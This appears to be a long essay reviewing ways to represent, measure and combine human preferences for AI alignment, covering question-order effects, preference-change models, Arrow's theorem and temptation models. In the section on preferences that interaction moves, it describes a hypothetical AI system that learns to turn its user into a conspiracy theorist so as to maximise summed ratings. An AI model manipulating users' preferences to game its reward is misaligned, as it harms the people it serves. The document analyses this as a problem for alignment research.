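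In the simplest case, an arrow of length one represents a person's state. Each question has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction, at right angles to each other. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. After she answers, the arrow points in the direction of her answer, so she is in a different state when she answers the next question.

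Suppose the "yes" directions for building a swimming pool and a tennis court are 30° apart. A resident's arrow is 30° from "yes" to the pool and 60° from "yes" to the court. If the council asks about the court first, she supports it with probability cos² 60° = 25%. If it asks about the pool first, she supports the pool with probability 75%. She then supports the court with probability 75% if she said yes to the pool and 25% if she said no. Her overall chance of supporting the court rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

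The order of the questions does not change the probability that she gives the same answer to both, which is cos² 30° = 75%. Zheng Wang and Busemeyer showed that this holds for any quantum model of this type, whatever its angles and number of dimensions, though the probability itself may differ. The prediction has no parameters to fit to the data, but it assumes that only the first answer changes the person's state between the questions.

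Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 on 70 national surveys in the United States, and it held up well. One well-known example comes from a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest:

| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Called Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Called Gore honest | 68% | 60% |

The order changed the answers about both men, but the share of people who gave matching answers was almost the same in both orders.

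This result is impressive because the model could easily have failed, but an ordinary explanation can produce it too. Suppose some people think only Gore is honest and, to seem consistent, repeat whatever they said first. They call both men dishonest if the interviewer starts with Clinton and both honest if the interviewer starts with Gore. Clinton then does better when he comes second and Gore does worse, but the number of people who give the same answer for both men doesn't change. David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder showed in 2018 that several models based on ordinary probability can satisfy the equality.

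The simplest quantum models also make predictions that fail. In the example of the pool and the court, the second answer matches the first 75% of the time whether the first was yes or no. Thomas Boyer-Kassem, Sébastien Duchêne and Eric Guerci tested this kind of symmetry in 2016 and found that most of the survey data violated it. In the Gallup poll, nearly everyone who called Clinton honest said the same of Gore, but many who called Clinton dishonest still thought Gore was honest. Models with more dimensions avoid this problem, but their flexibility makes them harder to test. The surveys are good evidence of a regularity in how order affects answers, but weaker evidence that people have no definite attitude until someone asks.

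### Preferences that interaction moves

The effect of a question may last beyond the next answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by including a person's preferences in the state that an AI system's actions can change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a transition equation of this form:

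(s′, θ′) is drawn from T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here *s* is the state of the world, θ is the person's state of mind, *a* is the system's action, and the primes mark their values one step later. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one state of mind and bad under another. Kanwal and Tran add the person's beliefs, *b*, and the way the system presents options and asks questions, *m*:

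(x′, θ′, b′) is drawn from P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

In their notation, *x* is the state of the world, and θ covers all layers of a person's preferences. Separating *a* from *m* lets an analyst ask whether Mara's priorities changed because of what an app recommended or how it asked about them.

These equations describe how preferences change but not which preferences should be used to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him a theory at every step gives a total of zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step therefore learns to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

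Using his original preferences would protect Bob but can harm other people. Derek wants to be a poet even though he knows it wouldn't make him happy, and if he became one he would come to hate it. A system that followed his original preferences would keep encouraging him to write however miserable he was. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a problem with each:

| Preferences used to judge each step | Main problem |
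|---|---|
| Those the person has at the time | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock her in or make her miserable later |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Those she has at the time, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
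| Those she has at the time, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One privileged set | Someone has to decide which set is right |
| Every possible set, compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule requires a system to do at least as well as inaction according to every state of mind the person could reach. Inaction always passes, because it does as well as itself. Any plan that might show Bob a conspiracy theory fails, because it is worse than inaction by his original preferences. Considering more states of mind can rule out more plans but can never readmit one. The rule therefore resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, except that the system should do nothing when a pair is unranked.

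The veto also extends to states of mind that only a harmful system would create. Suppose an app could either teach a student mathematics or make her addicted to games. The addicted version of her would rather play games than have a lesson, so her objection would count against the lesson even if she never became addicted. Excluding such states seems sensible, but it requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that this judgement can't be derived from the formal model, since the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a change that most people would welcome.

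Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence instead of forbidding it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as having no system or having a human tutor, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step. This would allow a tutor to change what a student cares about, but someone still has to choose the baseline, the caps and the measure of distance. As written, the limit also compares only average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to push a person strongly in either of two opposite directions could appear to have no influence.

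### Leading people to fit the model

If the question affects the answer, developers can also choose questions that produce the kind of answers their model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a computer game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. They taught people how the game was scored, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

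A person can reasonably compare routes by adding up the points scored along each, or by judging how far each decision fell short of the best one available. For example, a route that collects a coin while heading away from the destination may score more points than one that goes straight there, but it shows worse decisions. Most methods of learning from human feedback assume that people add up points, but people in one study tended to judge the decisions unless encouraged to do otherwise.

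The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging, with these results:

| What the researchers did | Adding up points | Judging decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant quantity for each route | Closer to the model | Closer to the model |
| Trained people to calculate it | Closer to the model | Closer to the model |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Closer to the model | No clear change |
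| Changed only the question | Slightly closer | No significant change |

In the last row, "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Training people to judge decisions did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect this was because the training tired them out. These people were also already close to the model without training, which left less room for improvement.

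In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the expected outcome of each route. The question instead moved their answers significantly towards judging decisions. Training people to add up points made their answers fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than ones learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem in the model.

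Most of these comparisons involved only nine or ten people per group, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The basic finding that people can adopt a way of judging is more secure, especially since displaying the quantities worked with about 40 people per group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying reward function. That is plausible in a game where the researchers supplied the scores. If Mara were comparing ways to spend her evenings, there would be no known score to check her answers against. Better agreement with a model might then mean that she was expressing her preferences more clearly or that she had adopted the model's assumptions.

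Different questions can also provide different information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where someone judging outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, while someone judging decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer who asks both questions and records which question each answer came from learns more than a developer who tries to make all the answers fit a single model.

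### What the extra fidelity costs

Comparing ten options in pairs takes 45 questions, or 225 under five different wordings. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is especially demanding because it requires that a person *never* choose the worse option. No finite set of wordings can establish this without a theory of how people would respond to the rest, and each new wording can only remove rankings. Models with task-dependent weights need fewer questions, but only if the weights stay the same across sets of options.

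Ordinary preference datasets often lack the repeated and reworded items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Without them, a developer can't tell whether an annotator's rating depends on the response or on how the question presented it.

Even with such data, a biased report of a fixed value can look the same as a changed preference. Asking the person again later, in a different way, would help distinguish them, because a reporting bias should disappear with the procedure that caused it, while a changed preference should persist. But the second question might also change the person's preference.

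A person can answer two questions for the first time in only one order. Researchers therefore assign different people to each order at random, which shows the average effect of the order but not whose answers it changed. Models of changing preferences are even harder to estimate, because an analyst has to learn how every action and question affects the person's next state while observing that state only through the person's answers. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the preferences and the way they change are already known. Kanwal and Tran suggest using simpler representations for systems whose influence is small and brief, and models of preference change for systems that people use for years.

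## Comparing and combining the layers of one person's preferences

Mara's layers of preference conflict over how to spend an evening, and they would even if no question or app ever changed her preferences. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know how serious the conflict is and what to suggest when she can't satisfy every layer. Both depend on the form used to represent each layer.

### Measuring conflict

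The series (S), the run (R) and the visit (V) score 10, 4 and 0 on Mara's wants. They score 0, 10 and 3 on her fitness goal, and 2, 0 and 10 on her family values. Kanwal and Tran suggest a different measure of disagreement for each kind of representation.

If we trust only the rankings, we can use Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs that two layers rank in opposite order and also appears in the Mallows model. If the scores are cardinal, we can treat each layer's three scores as a point and measure the straight-line distance between points. For her wants and her fitness goal, that distance is √(10² + 6² + 3²) = 12.0.

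If each layer gives a probability of choosing each option, we can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

The result is 0 if each option has the same probability under both layers and 1 if no option is possible under both. We can turn Mara's scores into probabilities by making each option's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is called the temperature. At T = 5, if Mara acted on her wants alone, she would choose the series 70% of the time, the run 21% and the visit 9%.

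| Layers | Pairs in opposite order | Distance between scores | Divergence at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants and fitness goal | 2 of 3 | 12.0 | 0.30 |
| Fitness goal and family values | 2 of 3 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Wants and family values | 2 of 3 | 13.4 | 0.36 |

The three conflicts look equal in the rankings, but by the scores the conflict between wants and family values is the largest, because the favourite in each of these layers scores 2 or less in the other.

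The divergence depends heavily on the temperature. At T = 1, each layer puts nearly all its probability on its top-ranked option, so all three divergences are about 0.99 or higher. At T = 50, each layer gives the options almost equal probability, and all three divergences are below 0.005. We could estimate the temperature if we saw choices based on each layer alone, but we only see Mara's choices.

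Kendall's measure avoids this problem but can exaggerate small differences. If the run scored 3 instead of 0 on her family values, it would rank just above the series there. Her family values would then order all three pairs differently from her wants, and only one pair differently from her fitness goal. The distance between her wants and her family values would fall only from 13.4 to 12.8.

Distances depend on the scale of the scores, which is a weakness. If every score in the family-values row were doubled, the row would describe that layer just as well, but its distance from Mara's wants would rise to 21.3. Kanwal and Tran therefore specify that the scores should be normalised, meaning put on a common scale. Mara's scores already run from 0 to 10 in every layer, but other scales are possible.

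Kanwal and Tran propose adding up the disagreement over time, optionally giving later conflicts less weight, and requiring an AI system to keep the total below a limit. This would discourage an app from repeatedly setting Mara's wants against her values. But the app could also reduce the total by making her stop caring about her mother. Their separate limit on how much a system may change a person's preferences would have to prevent that.

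### The person as a committee

The simplest way to combine rankings is to let the layers vote. For Mara's layers, majority rule produces Condorcet's cycle.

The mathematician Kenneth May found the same pattern in individuals. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, describes his experiment, in which 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
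|---|---|---|---|
| X | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| Z | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

X beats Y on two of the three attributes, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Seventeen students had this cycle of preferences, and the other 45 had transitive preferences. If the students had answered at random, about eight would have shown this cycle and about eight the reverse, but nobody showed the reverse. The cycle therefore seems to come from the way some students compared the partners. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that we should expect such cycles when people judge options by many criteria, and that utility theory cannot represent these preferences even approximately. However, nearly three-quarters of his students avoided the cycle.

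Fishburn thinks that reasonable people can have cyclic preferences. He gives an example with four equally likely events. One bet pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 or $7,000, depending on the event, and another pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 or $10,000. The first pays $1,000 more in three of the four cases, so some people may prefer it. Shifting the prizes the same way twice more gives a third and a fourth bet. By the same reasoning, these people may prefer the second bet to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth to the first. But all four bets offer the same chances of the same prizes. Counting the cases in which a bet pays more ignores that it pays $3,000 less in the remaining one, just as a vote among Mara's layers ignores how strong each layer's preference is.

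Other voting rules have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and two or more voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B.
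- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

Roff (1977), in *Irrational individuals and collective intransitivity*, adapted the theorem to a single person with several criteria. He concluded that, under a set of minimal conditions, any way of combining the criteria risks producing a cycle in that person's preferences.

The philosopher Susan Hurley disputed the first condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, she argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, always ranks the same options the same way. A rule for weighing moral criteria therefore need not work for every combination of rankings. Her argument is convincing for a fixed standard such as honesty, but less so for Mara's wants, which change when she is tired.

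Majority rule also works for some combinations of rankings. Suppose Mara is deciding whether to visit her mother for zero, one or three hours. If each layer ranks one length highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side, an odd number of layers will never produce a cycle. The winner is the top choice of the middle layer when the layers are ordered by their top choices. But the series, the run and the visit can't be arranged along a line in this way, because no layer could rank the middle option last, and each of Mara's three options comes last in one of her layers.

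Dropping the fourth condition allows the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, Mara's options tie at six points each. If a rerun of the series is added and every layer ranks it just below the new episode, first place is worth four points, and the new episode gets nine, the visit eight and the run seven. The new episode now wins only because of the added option, which no layer prefers to it.

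### Exchange rates between layers

Scores carry more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed that cardinal utilities don't avoid Arrow's problem unless they are comparable between voters. In Mara's case the voters are her layers, so we need to know how many points of want are worth one point of family value.

| How the scores are combined | S | R | V | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
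| Each layer counts once | 12 | 14 | 13 | Run |
| Family values count twice | 14 | 14 | 23 | Visit |
| Wants count twice | 22 | 18 | 13 | Series |
| Each layer's scores scaled to add up to 100 | 88 | 105 | 106 | Visit |

A small change in the weights can alter the result. The visit ranks above the run once family values count for more than 1.1 times as much as each of the other layers.

Normalising the scores doesn't determine how to weigh one layer against another either. The method in the first row gives every layer the same range, while the one in the last row gives every layer the same total number of points. Both treat the layers equally in some sense, but they lead to different choices of evening.

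One could also choose the weights that best predict Mara's behaviour. If she usually watches her series, her wants will get a large weight. This is sensible for a streaming service that wants to forecast demand, but it would be a poor basis for advice, because it measures how often she acts on her wants rather than how much they should count. The same method would give the unwilling addict's craving more weight each time he gave in.

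We could also ask Mara to make the trade-off herself. Suppose two evenings score the same for fitness, and she is indifferent between one that scores 10 for her wants and 0 for her values and one that scores 0 for her wants and 5 for her values. A point of value is then worth two points of want. This leaves the decision to her, but people give features different weights in different tasks, so her answer might depend on whether she chose between the evenings or filled in a missing score to make them equally appealing.

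Combining grades requires a weaker kind of comparison between layers. Suppose we grade each evening as excellent, acceptable, poor or terrible on each layer, then rank the evenings by their middle grades. The run might get "excellent" for her fitness goal, "acceptable" for her wants and "terrible" for her values, so its middle grade would be "acceptable". If the series and the visit both had a middle grade of "poor", the run would win. We don't need to know how much better "excellent" is than "acceptable", but each grade must mean the same thing in every layer. If the standards could differ greatly between layers, the grades would carry no more information than the rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's result would apply.

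### Ranking the rankings

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen proposed a structure that keeps the layers separate. He argued that a single ranking cannot represent a person's welfare, choices and moral judgements all at once. He also distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick, her wish to stop it comes from sympathy. If it does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something about it, her motive is commitment. Her choice may then differ from what is best for her own welfare.

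Sen suggested representing such judgements by ranking whole rankings. In an example from the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), someone ranks lamb above a vegetarian dish but would prefer to have the opposite ranking. Similarly, Mara may want the series more than the visit but wish she wanted the visit more. Ranking rankings captures Frankfurt's distinction between the two addicts, because only the unwilling addict has a view about which of his rankings should guide him.

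The structure is very expressive but grows quickly with the number of options. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can be ordered in 720 ways. With four options, there are 24 rankings and about 6 × 10²³ ways to order them. In practice, one would have to limit the comparison to a few rankings, such as those of Mara's three layers.

It is also unclear how a ranking of rankings should guide a choice. The woman who wishes she liked vegetarian food might order it to live up to that wish, or order the lamb because she still prefers it. Sen thought that we would need introspection and discussion, as well as observed choices, to learn how commitment affects behaviour. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) nevertheless looks for axioms that could link choices to underlying preferences when people do not consistently maximise utility.

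### Temptation and menus

People also reveal conflicting preferences when they limit their own options. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by noon, so in the morning she chooses a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Someone with a single fixed ranking would have no reason to do this, since she could ignore the hamburger.

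Their model has two utility functions. The first, u, ranks options when the person can commit to one in advance, and the second, v, measures how tempting each option is. The value of a menu A is:

U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v), with both maximums taken over the options in A

The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option she chooses.

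Suppose u is based on Mara's family values, so u is 10 for the visit and 2 for the series. Let temptation, v, be half her wants score, so v is 5 for the series and 0 for the visit.

| Menu | Calculation | Value | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit only | 10 − 0 | 10 | Visits |
| Visit or series | 10 − 5 | 5 | Visits |
| Series only | 7 − 5 | 2 | Watches |

Leaving her laptop at work would raise the value of her evening from 5 to 10, although she would visit her mother either way. If v were the full wants score, she would give in whenever both options were available, and the menu would be worth 2.

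This approach can also determine an exchange rate. In the table, having both options is worth as much to Mara as committing in advance to a draw with a 37.5% chance of the visit and a 62.5% chance of the series. An experimenter who found her indifferent between the two could calculate that resisting the series is as bad for her as losing five points on the scale of her family values.

The formula follows from the usual axioms of expected utility, applied to menus, plus an axiom called Set Betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu containing all the options from both must be no better than A and no worse than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this can fail. Mara might find it easy to resist either a series or a video game but exhausting to resist both, which would make the combined menu worse than either smaller one. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*,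 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, make a related objection. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding an option never changes which of the other options a person would choose. But a strong temptation may weaken her self-control. Mara might visit her mother when the only alternative is watching her series, but watch the series if she is also struggling to resist a party.

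The model also depends on a judgement about welfare. An older approach, which began with Robert Strotz in 1955, treats a person in the morning and at lunchtime as two selves with different preferences. Removing the hamburger then cannot be a clear improvement, because the lunchtime self loses something she wants. Gul and Pesendorfer instead assume that one person has the same preferences throughout, so removing an unwanted temptation makes her better off. When temptation is overwhelming, the two approaches predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from her choice of restaurant which account of her welfare is right.

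### How many layers do choices reveal?

A theory with several layers can explain choices that a single ranking can't, but it may be so flexible that it fits any choices at all. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who chooses one option from every possible menu. They say a set of rankings explains her choices if each choice is the best available option according to at least one of the rankings. They prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options.

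Two rankings are enough to explain Mara's choices. Suppose she picks the visit when all three options are available, and take the rankings V, S, R and R, S, V. The first explains her choice from the full menu. The two rankings disagree about every pair, so one of them always matches what she picks from a pair, even if her choices form a cycle. We therefore cannot infer from her choices from these menus that she has three layers, or even that the two rankings correspond to anything in her mind.

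The explanation is more meaningful if a few rankings account for choices among many options. Kalai and colleagues show that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. Two rankings would therefore be unlikely to explain all of someone's choices among 20 options by chance.

However, the number of rankings need not match the number of considerations. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, but explaining her choices from 16 wines takes four rankings. Explaining the choices of someone who always takes the middle option may take nearly as many rankings as there are options. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposing considerations, balanced in every choice, may explain this preference for the middle better. Their method would not detect this balancing because it explains each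 choice with a single ranking.

Models that combine several utilities in each choice are similarly flexible. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* reports that, under an assumption about scale, five "reasons" are generically enough to account for each "mistake", a departure from what a single ranking predicts.

Choice frequencies also can't always show whether people have fixed rankings. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) imagine a population in which half the people rank chicken above steak, half rank steak above chicken, and everyone ranks frogs' legs last. The same frequencies could come from people with no fixed ranking, if half chose chicken over steak but switched to steak when frogs' legs were also on the menu, and the other half did the reverse. If the split were 51% to 49%, at least 2% of the population would have to be following a ranking, but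 the others might not be.

A better test would be to specify the layers before looking at the choices. We could ask Mara what she feels like doing, what would help her fitness and what she owes her mother, and then predict that she will follow her wants on weekdays and her values on Sundays. If she regularly visited her mother on Tuesdays and watched her series on Sundays, the prediction would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call for research on structured explanations of this kind, which include a rule for when each ranking applies.

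### Which layer has authority?

Even a successful prediction would not show which layer an assistant should serve. One view is that the more reflective layer should prevail, because a person considers her urges when she reflects, whereas her urges arise without regard to anything else. Kanwal and Tran say it is unclear which layer is authoritative, but one of their examples favours this view. In it, someone works longer hours to support her family and ends up neglecting them. Kanwal and Tran suggest that restoring coherence may require changing her goal of earning more so that it again serves her deeper commitment to her family.

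In Arrow's terms, this makes the reflective layer a dictator. A dictator would be unfair to the other members of a committee, but urges are not people, so overruling them need not wrong anyone. The view looks less attractive if we apply it to each evening separately, since Mara would have to visit her mother every night to follow her family values. It is more plausible if her reflective preferences cover whole weeks, because she may think a good week includes some evenings in front of the television.

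On a second view, no layer has special authority. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values will change, for example by becoming a parent, should treat himself as a corporate entity made up of different selves and act on a weighted average of their values. Mara's layers exist at the same time, unlike Pettigrew's selves, but the weights determine the answer in both cases. Someone who rejects all such weights can leave the options unranked and let Mara decide, but then cannot advise her.

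On a third view, whichever layer the person endorses at the time has authority. Mara may sincerely think after a hard week that she should rest, and on Sunday that she should see her mother. This view fits the evidence that people often settle trade-offs only when they have to choose. But her answer depends on when we ask. In the middle of an episode, she may endorse watching another one and regret it by midnight.

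Kanwal and Tran would ask the person at the end of the period whether she would have preferred some readily available alternative. Pettigrew discusses an objection to a similar test for nudges, which are ways of steering people without removing their options. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. Asking her both before and after would reveal the disagreement, but we would still have to decide which answer to follow.

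The third view seems most reasonable for Mara's free evenings, because she can easily choose differently the next day. Addiction is harder, since giving in tonight may make it more difficult to resist tomorrow. If an addict asks a friend in advance to keep the drug away from him, the friend has a good reason to follow that request rather than a later craving. But the woman who was brought up to be ashamed of painting might also ask a friend to take away her brushes. Her request would have the same form as the addict's, so the friend would have to ask why she was making it.
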